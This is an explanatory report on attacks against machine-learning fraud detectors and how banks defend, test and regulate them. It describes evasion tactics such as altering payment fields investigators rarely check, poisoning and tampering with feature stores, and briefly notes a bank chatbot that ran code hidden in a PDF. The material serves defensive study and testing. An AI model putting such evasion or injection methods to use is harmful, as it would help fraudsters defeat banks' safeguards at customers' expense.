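Adversarial training did best on all three datasets. On two of them, the trained model scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended model did without an attack, which is a little suspicious. Training on altered records may have improved the model in general, or the attack may have become less effective against the new model, as happens with gradient masking. Zeng and colleagues trained and tested with the same attack at the same strength, so their results cannot separate these explanations, and an adaptive attacker might do better.

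*TabularBench* used a stronger attack and found that the benefit of adversarial training depends on the network. On the Lending Club data, adversarial training raised the share of attacked bad loans recognised from 7.9% to 70.3% in one network and from 0% to 63.0% in another. A third improved only from 2.4% to 10.4%. The remaining two collapsed, and one of them no longer recognised any bad loans, attacked or not. A bank should therefore first test the retrained model on ordinary frauds.

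The attacker budget assumed in training matters as much as the method. Kireev and colleagues found that their trained models held up until the attacker spent more than that budget. On home loans, training that treated every application as equally valuable sometimes increased the attacker's profit. Assuming a larger budget for applications that offered the attacker more to gain worked better, and did reasonably well even against attackers who did not care about profit. Since a bank rarely knows what its attackers want, this seems the safer choice.

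Decision trees have no gradient, and finding the smallest change that evades a set of trees can take up to an hour per record, which is far too slow for training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, instead account for the attacker as each tree is grown. Suppose the training program considers a split at €500, and a fraudster could lower the amount by up to €100. Frauds between €500 and €600 could then fall on either side of the split. The program places these records on whichever side makes the split look worst, and keeps the split only if it is still the best one available.

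The test used links posted by Twitter spammers and sorted 25 features by how expensive each was to raise or lower. The attacker knew the whole model, and an exact solver found the cheapest way to evade it. The best model made evasion 10.6 times as expensive. This is stronger evidence than most because no attack could be cheaper under the assumed costs. The test would still need to be repeated on payments, where the costs are different.

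### Clipping and ensembles

Clipping replaces extreme values with the most extreme value that the bank considers normal. *FraudBench* set the limit at three standard deviations from the average, and the defence gave no reliable benefit. This is because an attacker who moves each feature by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely goes near the limit. Clipping can also remove evidence of fraud. If payments average €80 with a standard deviation of €200, clipping reduces every payment above €680 to €680, so a €5,000 fraud looks much less unusual than it is.

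The *FraudBench* results give a bank no reason to count an ensemble of several models as a defence, though they are not good enough to reject ensembles either. In principle, an ensemble is safer because a fraudster would have to fool most of its models at once. On the credit-card data, the ensemble had the highest average score, but those results rest on about 10 frauds. On the other datasets, it did no better than the undefended network or far worse. Its score of 0.030 on IEEE-CIS is slightly below that of a random ranking, which is odd because the attack barely harmed the neural network inside the ensemble. The ensemble also contains trees, and *FraudBench* does not explain how it ran a gradient attack through them.

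### Relying on what the fraudster cannot change

A bank could remove from its fraud detector every feature that an attacker controls, so that nobody within the threat model could evade it by altering a payment. Kireev and colleagues used this defence as a baseline that any other has to beat, and measured how it affects accuracy when there is no attack.

| Task | All features | Only features the attacker cannot change | Guessing |
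|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| IEEE-CIS payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

For bot detection, this defence barely reduces accuracy, so more elaborate defences have little point. For home loans, it leaves a model barely better than guessing, because applicants could influence 28 of the 33 features. On the payments data, it lowers accuracy by seven percentage points, which is still a smaller loss than from adversarial training against a $30 attack budget.

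Few banks would want a detector that ignores the amount of a payment. A milder defence is to keep the amount, add features that are hard for an attacker to control, such as a shop's recent fraud rate, and check that the model gives them substantial weight. Which features qualify depends on what the attacker can see, so a bank should review the list after a breach of its transaction store.

### Hiding scores and adding human review

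Showing outsiders only the detector's decision makes it harder to copy, but protects less against evasion, because some attacks need only the decision. *FraudBench* tested one of these, HopSkipJump, on boosted trees. On the credit-card payments, it cut PR-AUC to 0.002, while an attack that used the model's scores left it at 0.774. The two attacks may not be directly comparable, because HopSkipJump starts from a record that already passes and may have made larger changes than the other attack was allowed. The test was also small, but it is enough to show that hiding the scores does not by itself make a model robust. Researchers have since designed decision-only attacks specifically for tabular data, as in *Boundary on the Table* (2025).

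Hiding the score makes each attempt less informative, which matters most when thieves lose cards through failed attempts. The reinforcement-learning attack in *FRAUD-RLA* still learned from acceptances and refusals alone, so hiding scores works best together with fast card blocking and limits on repeated attempts.

Human investigators can notice things that a model misses, such as a delivery address that makes no sense. But they mainly see payments that the detector has flagged, which don't include successful evasions. An attacker can also plan for their checks. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* weighted each field by how often investigators check it, and directed its attack towards fields that people rarely look at. The attack altered up to 64% fewer commonly checked fields than standard attacks did.

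A bank can reduce both problems by sending investigators a random sample of the payments that passed, and by varying which fields they examine. Random checks take a lot of work, though. In the earlier example of a million payments, the detector passed 993,648, of which 340 were frauds, so investigators would check about 2,900 payments for each fraud they found. If fraudsters learned to evade the detector and the number of missed frauds tripled, about one check in 975 would find a fraud. The sample would stop few frauds, but a rise like that could reveal an evasion campaign weeks before customers' complaints did.

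### What robustness costs on clean data

Most defences make a detector perform somewhat worse when it is not under attack. Three of the models that Chen and colleagues trained show how much this loss, relative to normal training, can vary.

| Model | Cost of evasion | Honest links flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1× | 0.89% |
| Trained against small changes | 9.9× | 2.05% |
| Trained against medium changes | 10.6× | 4.09% |
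| Trained against large changes | 3.4× | 9.62% |

Preparing the model for medium changes instead of small ones doubled the false alarms for almost no extra protection, and preparing it for large changes made both false alarms and protection worse. A bank should try several settings, because the strictest may not be the safest. False alarms also rose by at least 13% when Paladini and colleagues added artificial frauds to an Italian bank's training data.

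Some results suggest that a model can become more robust without performing worse on unaltered data. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) reports that adversarial training improved a credit model's performance on such data, but it is a single-author preprint and the attacks in it were small. In *TabularBench*, one network recognised 73.9% of unaltered bad loans after adversarial training, up from 69.5%. That figure covers only the bad loans, so a model can raise it just by rejecting more applicants, including good ones. *FraudBench* gives no scores on unaltered data for its defended models, so readers cannot tell whether the defences made performance on that data worse.

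Whether a defence is worth its extra false alarms depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a defence raises recall during an evasion campaign from 40% to 60%, but also raises the share of honest payments that the bank flags from 0.5% to 0.6%. Out of a million payments, it catches 340 more frauds, worth about €26,000 at the European average of €76 each, and flags about 1,000 more honest payments. It pays for itself if a false alarm costs the bank less than €26. If such campaigns are under way only one month in ten, and the defence catches no extra fraud the rest of the time, the limit drops to €2.60, and a single phone call to a customer could cost more than that.

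## What happens to fraud detection when the bank itself is under cyber-attack?

A detector that resists evasion can still fail if its server is down or its data is wrong. During a cyber-attack on the bank, intruders may disable the scoring service, alter the payment histories used to compute its features, steal the model, or steal log-ins that let them make payments from customers' accounts. In 2018 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and other UK regulators listed preventing a rise in fraud during an incident as one requirement of resilience.

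### When payments go unscored

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments an hour, including 17 frauds of €300 each. Its detector catches 80% of the frauds, so the bank loses €1,020 an hour. If the detector goes offline and the bank lets every payment through, the loss rises to €5,100 an hour. If criminals notice and make 50 times as many attempts, it reaches €255,000. Refusing every payment would prevent that loss but would also block the 9,983 legitimate ones.

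The bank could instead refuse only large payments. The table adds a €100 limit, assuming that 15% of honest payments are larger and that fraudsters reduce each payment to €100. It also assumes that the working detector wrongly flags 0.5% of honest payments.

| Policy | Hourly loss, usual attempts | Hourly loss, 50 times as many | Honest payments stopped per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector working | €1,020 | €51,000 | 50 |
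| Everything passes unscored | €5,100 | €255,000 | 0 |
| Payments over €100 refused | €1,700 | €85,000 | About 1,500 |
| Everything refused | €0 | €0 | 9,983 |

At the usual level of fraud, refusing every payment is cheaper than allowing every payment only if each refused honest payment costs the bank less than about €0.51. With 50 times as many fraud attempts, that threshold rises to about €26. The cheaper choice can therefore change during an outage, but without its detector the bank may not notice the rise in fraud until customers complain.

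In August 2025, PayPal's system for filtering out fraudulent direct debits broke down, and the company apparently sent all its debits to banks unchecked, according to a newspaper report cited by stol.it. German banks responded by blocking PayPal payments. The newspaper put the blocked payments at more than €10 billion, but a banking source gave Reuters a wider range that started lower, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. KPMG's *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026), which does not name PayPal, cites estimates that the failure affected several hundred thousand customers. Although these accounts describe a system failure rather than a cyber-attack, they show that if one company lets payments through unchecked, others may refuse its legitimate payments along with the fraudulent ones.

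After a series of cyber-attacks in 2025, Brazil's central bank capped transfers by certain institutions at 15,000 reais, or about $2,767. Ayres (2025), in *Brazil's Central Bank enhances security of the financial system*, reports that 99% of corporate transfers were already below that amount. In one of the attacks, thieves reportedly used an IT supplier's valid credentials to steal $130 million through Sinqia, a company that connects banks to the country's instant payment system. Sinqia suspended processing, and some of the money has since been recovered, according to Vixio's *Brazil's New Payment Rules Raise Compliance Stakes For Banks And Fintechs*.

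At the new limit, stealing $130 million would take about 47,000 transfers, which gives a bank many more chances to notice. But a limit on size alone does little against software that can send thousands of small payments. In the invented example, fraudsters who made three €100 payments instead of each €300 one would steal just as much, so the bank would also have to limit the number of payments per card or account. The size limit also has to cover any backup route. Banco Central do Brasil's *Informe STR 020/2025* (2025) applies it even to transfers that an institution sends through the central bank's emergency internet channel.

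### How much does fraud rise when a bank is in trouble?

The 50-fold rise is hypothetical, but the British bank TSB reported a larger one after a move to a new computer system went wrong in April 2018. Its chief executive, Paul Pester, told a parliamentary committee that the fraud attack was "70 times the level we were expecting", according to Thomas (2018), in *More than 1,300 TSB customers suffer fraud from IT meltdown*. TSB had planned for fraud attacks to quadruple after the move, so 70 times the expected level would be 280 times normal. However, Computer Weekly, citing a later investigation by the law firm Slaughter and May, compares the peak with normal levels. Pester makes the same comparison in a live report of the hearing archived by News Sniffer, so 70 times normal is probably right.

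Financial Reporter's *1,300 TSB accounts hit by fraud during IT failure* says that criminals tried to compromise about 2,200 customers' accounts between 23 April and 31 May, and that about 1,300 of these attempts led to losses. The attacks peaked on 15 May, about three weeks after the IT failure began. Criminals exploited the publicity and confusion to trick customers into giving away their account details. Pester said the bank's system still blocked accounts with unusual activity, but the committee's chair, Nicky Morgan, said it had not been working properly. The case shows how strongly criminals can respond to a bank's visible problems, but it doesn't measure what happens when payments aren't scored for fraud.

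Criminals can also cause the disruption themselves through a denial-of-service attack, flooding a website with so much traffic that customers cannot use it. KrebsOnSecurity (2013) describes such an attack on Bank of the West in California on 24 December 2012, while thieves were taking more than $900,000 from the accounts of a construction firm, Ascent Builders. The thieves had infected the firm's computer with malware, which also kept the firm's financial controller from reaching the bank's website. They sent the money through 62 people recruited to pass it on, and the bank had recovered about half by February 2013.

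The flood hit the bank's website and worked by keeping staff busy, and nothing in the account suggests that it disabled a fraud detector. The OCC, a US bank regulator, warned in *Alert 2012-16* (2012) that criminals also used these floods to stop customers from reporting fraud or receiving the bank's alerts. A later joint statement by US regulators, FFIEC's *Distributed Denial-of-Service (DDoS) Cyber-Attacks, Risk Mitigation, and Additional Resources*, tells banks to have enough staff for the whole attack. The regulators revised it in June 2026, but its examples of this tactic are from 2012 and shortly afterwards, so it is weak evidence of how common the tactic is now.

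An attacker could also overload the fraud team by making the detector raise false alarms, which Lunghi and colleagues (2023) mention as a form of denial of service. A criminal with many stolen card numbers could submit thousands of obviously suspicious small payments, then attempt a few large frauds while investigators worked through the queue.

### Stale and false histories

A fraud detector can keep scoring payments after the data behind its aggregated features has stopped arriving. Suppose a detector adds 0.8 to a payment's log-odds of fraud for each earlier payment in the past hour, and the bank blocks any payment with a fraud probability above 10%. A thief is making a sixth payment within an hour. With the correct count of five earlier payments, the log-odds are 0.6 and the probability is 65%. If the data feed has failed and the software replaces the missing count with zero, the log-odds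 fall to −3.4 and the probability to 3%, so the bank approves the payment and its systems record no error.

A missing feed can also cause the bank to block honest customers. If the bank loses the list of countries where each card has been used, every country may look new. In a detector that adds 2 to the log-odds for a new country, this could raise the fraud probability of an ordinary €100 purchase at night from 1.6% to 10.9%, just over the limit.

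Features that cover a short period go out of date fastest. A card's average spending over 30 days will barely change in three hours, but a count of payments in the last hour will be useless by then. This is a serious weakness during an attack, because counts over short periods reveal sudden bursts of payments.

An intruder who can edit the feature store could do the same damage deliberately. The intruder could make selected frauds look ordinary, without touching the model, by marking a foreign country as familiar or resetting a card's payment count. The nearest documented cases involve other controls. JD Supra summarises a warning from US regulators that attackers on payment systems had used malware to switch off security logs and reports, which delayed the discovery of fraudulent transfers. Criminals had also changed cash machine settings through online control panels, according to American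 Banker's *Regulators Release Joint Statements On Cyber Attacks*.

None of these cases includes a measurement of how much fraud a detector misses when a feed stops. In 2023 Lunghi and colleagues still listed tests of attacks under concept drift and delayed labels as future work. A bank can measure the effect of a lost feed by running an old month of payments through the detector, freezing one feed at a time, and counting the extra frauds it misses. The results would also show which feeds most need a backup.

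### When thieves have the model or the histories

In the 2020 tests on an Italian bank's transfers, only attackers with a complete copy of the detector gained much from inside knowledge. A bank should therefore be concerned if attackers steal its feature code, but the problem is much more urgent if they also steal the weights and the customers' histories.

Stolen transaction histories would help a card thief work out why the detector treats two cards differently. If the breach also included thousands of card numbers, the thief could probe the detector with a new card each time, so it would matter less if the bank later blocked the cards already used.

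Retraining on newer data makes the stolen weights out of date, but the thief can still use the old model as a surrogate for the new one. The thief would no longer be certain of success, though surrogates worked well enough in the 2020 tests that the risk remains considerable. Adding features the thief has never seen might help more.

### Frauds from real accounts

Fraud committed with stolen log-ins may differ from the fraud in the training data. A detector trained mainly on stolen-card fraud may rely on signs such as an unfamiliar device or country. In the Ascent Builders case, the thieves controlled the customer's own computer, so those signs could have been absent. A new recipient or an unusual amount may still reveal the fraud, but only if the detector gives these features enough weight.

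Suppose the detector catches 80% of the 17 usual frauds each hour but only 30% of frauds from customers' real accounts. After a breach, criminals add 34 of these an hour. The bank catches about 24 of the 51 frauds, so its recall falls to 47%. The number of frauds triples, but the hourly loss rises eightfold, from €1,020 to €8,160. These rates are invented, and neither the TSB nor the Ascent Builders case gives a detector's recall before and after the change.

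Attackers with stolen staff log-ins may bypass the fraud detector. According to the NCUA, a US regulator of credit unions, attackers have used operators' valid credentials to create, approve and submit payment messages between banks. A detector that scores only customers' payments would miss these transfers, so the bank needs separate limits and checks for payments started with staff log-ins.

### An emergency at Tesco Bank

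An attack on Tesco Bank in November 2016 shows what can go wrong when staff have to improvise. The attackers most likely used a program to generate valid debit-card numbers, and did not steal customers' data. FCA's *Final Notice* (2018) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 02:00 | Attackers begin with 579 fraudulent payments |
| Saturday 04:00 | The fraud system starts texting customers, who phone the bank |
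| Saturday 08:25 | Staff email the team that writes fraud rules, but nobody checks its inbox at weekends |
| Saturday 23:00 | A manager phones the analyst on call |
| Sunday 01:45 | The team adds a rule to block certain contactless payments from Brazil |
| Sunday 07:00 | The team discovers that the rule is not working |
| Monday 03:35 | The bank blocks all online and contactless debit-card payments, which stops the fraud |
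| Monday 17:10 | The bank lifts that block |
| Wednesday 08:00 | All customers can use their cards again |

The new rule failed because the team had entered the code for the euro instead of the country code for Brazil, and nobody checked whether it worked. Even the corrected rule let some frauds through. Outside experts found that payments on cards the bank had replaced as lost or stolen were bypassing the fraud system, even though it was running.

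When attempts peaked at 80,000, the bank's systems stopped about 90%, so about 8,000 got through. The attackers took £2.26 million. On the Sunday, the fraud line received 3,887 calls, compared with the bank's forecast of 61, and 94% of callers gave up. Customers also had missed payments, including 668 unpaid direct debits.

The bank's final block was a reasonable compromise, because customers could still withdraw cash and pay by chip and PIN, but it would have helped much more if the bank had imposed it on Saturday morning. Visa had warned the bank about this type of fraud a year earlier, and the bank had blocked it on credit cards but not on debit cards.

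### Preparing a fallback

A bank can write and test its emergency rules before an attack. One rule might allow small payments by chip and PIN but refuse online payments to new shops. The rules should use details that arrive with the payment, since stored histories may be missing or false. Staff also need to know who can switch the rules on at night. Within minutes of switching them on, staff should check that the payments they meant to stop are being blocked.

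Extra authentication, such as asking the customer to confirm a payment in an app, lets the bank approve some payments it would otherwise refuse. It adds less protection if the thief controls the customer's phone, and it fails if the attack has cut off the bank's messages. The bank therefore needs a rule for customers it can't reach, such as allowing only small payments to recipients they have paid before.

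The bank can set up some alarms without machine learning. It can compare the number of payments it approves with the number it scores, which would reveal payments skipping the detector, as they did at Tesco Bank. It can also raise an alarm when a data feed is late or contains an unusual share of zeros.

A change in the scores can reveal less obvious faults. In the invented example, the working detector flags about 64 payments an hour, of which 50 are honest. If flags occur independently, the total will rarely fall below 40 by chance, so a lower count suggests a broken feed or an altered threshold. A 50-fold attack would raise the total to about 730. Real payment volumes vary through the day, so the bank should compare each hour with the same hour in previous weeks.

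### Getting back to normal

Once the scoring service works again, the bank can score the payments it let through and try to stop those that are not yet final. Tesco Bank delayed posting most of the fraudulent payments to customers' accounts, so it debited customers only £1,830. Its own net loss was £700,000. Instant transfers leave much less time for this, which is a good reason to set stricter emergency limits on them than on card payments.

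If intruders may have changed the model, the bank can return to an earlier version stored where they could not reach it. It should first check that version on known frauds and confirm that the thresholds are correct. An older model may miss recent types of fraud, and it is a poor choice if the intruders have a copy. If the features are still wrong, the bank also has to rebuild them from its main payment records before trusting any model's scores.

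The payments from the attack can then corrupt the next model if the bank labels undetected frauds as genuine. In a ten-hour outage with 50 times the usual attempts, letting everything through would add 8,500 frauds to the records, compared with about 2,450 that the working detector would miss in a normal month. Lunghi and colleagues note that recent data can have a disproportionate effect on a retrained model, which makes these errors more dangerous. Waiting for customers' complaints before retraining is therefore especially important after an outage, and the bank should leave any payments whose features it cannot rebuild out of the training data.

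## Who must test an AI system's resilience, and how is it done?

Large banks in the European Union must let hired attackers try to break into their live systems at least once every three years. None of the main EU, UK or US rules expressly requires a bank to test whether attackers can fool its fraud detector.

### Three kinds of test

In a penetration test, testers try to break into the software around a model. They first agree with the bank on which system to test, such as the service that scores payments. They might find an unpatched server, or a staff account that can change the score at which the bank blocks a payment.

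In red-teaming of a model, the testers attack through its inputs, outputs or training data. For a fraud detector, they could proceed like this:

1. They agree with the bank on what the simulated fraudster wants, knows and can change.
2. They choose methods of attack. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, helps here. Testers pick the entries that apply and record each result under the catalogue's name for it, so the next team can see what nobody has tried.
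3. They attack a copy of the detector, making only changes that a fraudster could make.
4. They repeat the best attacks on the live service with the bank's own test cards, to see whether the rules, investigators or card blocking stop what the model missed.

Standards give testers a list of points to check. One published in 2025 by ETSI, a European standards body, also calls for independent testers with skills relevant to AI.

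A threat-led test covers a whole institution. The testers imitate particular criminals or state hackers who might attack it, and most of the staff don't know that a test is under way.

| Test | What it might find at a bank | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | A way to edit the payment histories behind the detector's features | Frauds that pass without any break-in |
| Red-teaming of the model | Payments on stolen cards that score as ordinary | A stolen staff password that gives access to the model |
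| Threat-led test | A route from a phishing email to the payment system, and how long staff take to notice | Any system or method outside the chosen scenarios |

### A threat-led test, step by step

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to about twenty kinds of financial company since 17 January 2025, according to ActuIA's *AI & Banks*. Most of them must test the systems behind their critical functions every year, for example with vulnerability scans and penetration tests. Only some must also undergo threat-led tests. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets detailed rules for threat-led tests, which follow TIBER-EU, a framework that Europe's central banks already used.

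A national authority decides who takes part, or the European Central Bank (ECB) for the eurozone's most significant banks. The default list includes banks that regulators class as systemically important, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. It also includes clearing houses and the largest exchanges and insurers. The authority can excuse a company whose risks don't justify a test, or add one that is not on the list. A test then runs as follows:

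1. **Preparation.** The authority notifies the bank, which appoints a small control team to manage the test in secret. The bank has three months to submit a plan and a code name, and six months to specify which functions and systems the test will cover.
2. **Threat intelligence.** An outside company typically spends about four weeks working out who might attack the bank and how. It looks for leaked passwords, imitation web addresses and information on sale to criminals. The head of the control team then selects at least three scenarios. The intelligence report must include attacks on availability, integrity and confidentiality.
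3. **Covert attack.** For at least 12 weeks, the testers attack the live systems and try to reach agreed targets, called flags. The bank's defenders don't know about the test. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that the test still reaches the later defences.
4. **Joint review.** The control team tells the defenders about the test, and both sides write reports. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, they replay it together and try out further attacks.
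5. **Repair.** Once the authority has accepted both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a plan for fixing each weakness, including its root cause and who is responsible.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) says that the chosen institutions must repeat the exercise at least every three years, although DORA lets the authority change the interval. Banks that share a supplier can also hold a pooled test, which must include the supplier's systems in at least one scenario. A pooled test would suit a company that runs fraud detectors for many banks.

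These tests carry some risk because they use live systems. The European Commission warns of crashes and lost data, and the control team can suspend a test that threatens the bank's services.

### Have the tests included machine-learning models?

These rules do not exclude fraud detectors. The test covers critical functions, which almost certainly include payments. A flag could be getting a fraudulent test payment past the detector or changing its threshold unnoticed. One scenario may also be forward-looking and even fictional, which would suit an attack that researchers have demonstrated but no criminal is known to have used.

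However, the regulation never mentions AI. It lists the skills that outside testers need, including social engineering, physical break-ins and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). A team could have all these skills even if none of its members had ever attacked a model. Poisoning would be especially awkward to test on a live system. Testers are not allowed to make uncontrolled changes to the bank's data, and any test frauds that went undetected could enter the next model's training data unless the bank removed them first.

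The best public evidence of what such tests find comes from CBEST, the UK's equivalent. UK regulators require CBEST tests for systemically important firms, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* summarises 13 of them. Testers exploited unpatched systems, passwords kept in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that did not check who was calling. Some firms did not adequately separate their development systems from those that served customers.

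None of these technical findings concerns a machine-learning model. The Bank of England mentions that firms increasingly depend on AI and that attackers use it to automate their work. Individual results are confidential, so a few tests may have included a model without the public hearing of it. But if testers had often attacked models, the summary would probably show some sign of it.

### Supervisors and AI that can hack

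In 2026 supervisors were more concerned about AI as a weapon against banks. In April, after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, the US Treasury Secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting, according to CNA's *ECB to quiz bankers about risks of Anthropic's new AI model*. Stanciuc's (2026) *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* reports that the regulator emailed the warning to banks' technology chiefs the same month.

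The ECB summoned banks to a meeting in May. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, said that attackers might now need only 30 minutes to work out which flaw a software patch repairs. A bank that takes weeks to install the patch is exposed for the rest of that time. The Irish Times' *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws* (2026) adds that European banks could not use Mythos to check their own systems, although some American competitors could.

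The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, reports in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) how AI models performed in a simulated attack on a company network. The UK's AI Security Institute uses this 32-step simulation and estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average, while the latest models could complete every step on the same budget. The simulation does not show that a model could breach a well-defended bank.

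On 7 July the ECB set a deadline of 31 October for the banks it directly supervises to submit action plans. In its letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), the ECB asks them to install patches faster, improve monitoring and check their suppliers. It also recommends exercises that simulate fast, high-volume attacks, but does not ask banks to test their own models against attack.

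Other central banks were less prescriptive. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called the ECB's warning sensible but said of his own approach, "It's not about issuing edicts." Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, favoured a lighter touch for lower-risk uses of AI, according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*.

The ECB has good reason to put basic security first, because its latest annual review found weaknesses in cybersecurity and IT at 92% of lenders, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). The ESRB says that institutions need to know where they and their suppliers use AI. A bank without a list of these uses could not test its models properly, even if a supervisor required it to.

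### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no minimum score, and suppliers of most kinds of high-risk system check their own compliance. A law passed in 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

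Annex III includes systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy but excludes those that detect financial fraud. From December 2027, a bank's model for scoring loan applicants will therefore have to resist poisoning and evasion. Its model for blocking card fraud will not have to, although it faces paid adversaries every day and may have a similar design and much the same customer data. The exclusion depends on what the system is for, so a bank that also used its fraud score to decide on loans could probably not rely on the exclusion.

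The exception has a reasonable purpose, since a detector protects customers and heavy paperwork could slow its updates. DORA still applies to the software, and data-protection law still applies to the records. EU payment rules come closer to requiring a test of the model itself. A bank may skip an extra identity check on some online payments if its own analysis rates them as low-risk. An auditor must then examine the bank's method, model and fraud rates every year, but is not required to test the model by attacking it.

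Developers of the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind leading chatbots, have stricter duties. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to carry out and document adversarial testing, protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents. These tests do not cover what a bank later connects to the model. For example, more thorough testing of the underlying model would not have prevented the flaw that let the business bank's chatbot run code hidden in a PDF.

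### Reporting a breach

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. A supplier must inform its client without undue delay, and the client's 72 hours generally start then, which can be long after the theft. Fireworks AI, for example, alerted Notion 27 days after discovering the intruder.

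The theft of a detector's weights may count as a breach of personal data. The European Data Protection Board said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so whether the theft is a breach depends on how easily someone could recover people's details from the model. A bank that had already tested its model for membership inference could judge this much more easily within three days.

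Financial regulators set shorter deadlines, which apply even if no personal data is involved. DORA requires a bank to submit a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. US banks have 36 hours to tell their regulator about a serious computer-security incident. A fraudster who evades a detector one payment at a time would probably trigger none of these reports, because there is no intrusion and each loss is small.

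### Model-risk guidance in the United States and the UK

American banks long used a document called SR 11-7 to manage the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. In April 2026 three US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

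The new guidance covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a typical fraud detector. It does not cover a bank's chatbot or simple handwritten blocking rules. It advises banks to validate a model before using it, have independent experts challenge it, and compare its predictions with what happened. The same applies to models bought from outside suppliers.

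The guidance doesn't mention attackers. This matters because banks record unreported frauds as legitimate payments, so a fraud that evades the model can count as a correct prediction when predictions are compared with outcomes. An independent expert could decide to attack the model to test it, but the guidance doesn't suggest this. The regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

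UK banks must set a limit on how much disruption each important service can suffer. Since March 2025, they have had to be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. These rules give a bank good reason to prepare for its fraud detector going offline. They are less useful against evasion, because payments run normally while the detector misses fraud.

The UK has its own model-risk principles, in force since May 2024. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says they have "enforcement bite", unlike the American guidance. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* says the principles apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. The Bank planned to build on them in 2026.

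### Are these rules enough?

There is a good case that the existing testing rules are enough for fraud detectors. A detector is part of a bank's IT systems, so DORA's yearly tests and threat-led tests can already include it. The CBEST results show that large firms still have the ordinary weaknesses behind most of the known breaches, whereas published research documents no case of a criminal using machine learning to evade a payment detector. Banks also have a financial reason to test their detectors without being told to, because EU law generally requires them to refund payments the customer did not authorise.

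But a bank could pass every test of its network and still have a detector that is easy to evade, since a thief with a stolen card doesn't need to break in. The refund rule is a weaker incentive than it seems, because a bank that has never attacked its own detector doesn't know how much an evasion campaign could cost it. The interval between tests is also a problem, because a detector retrained every night changes about 1,100 times in three years, and the results of even a thorough attack on it would soon be out of date.

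On balance, the rules allow banks to test their models but do too little to make them. The lack of documented attacks by criminals is a reason to keep the extra requirements small. A supervisor could ask that each threat-led test include one scenario involving the fraud detector and at least one tester with experience of attacking models. The 12 weeks would be more than enough, because an automated attack can finish within hours. For EU banks that already have a yearly audit of their fraud model, the auditor could repeat a fixed set of attacks and report whether more succeed than the year before. A fixed set would not show how well the detector withstands a new method, so testers in the threat-led test would still need to be free to invent one.
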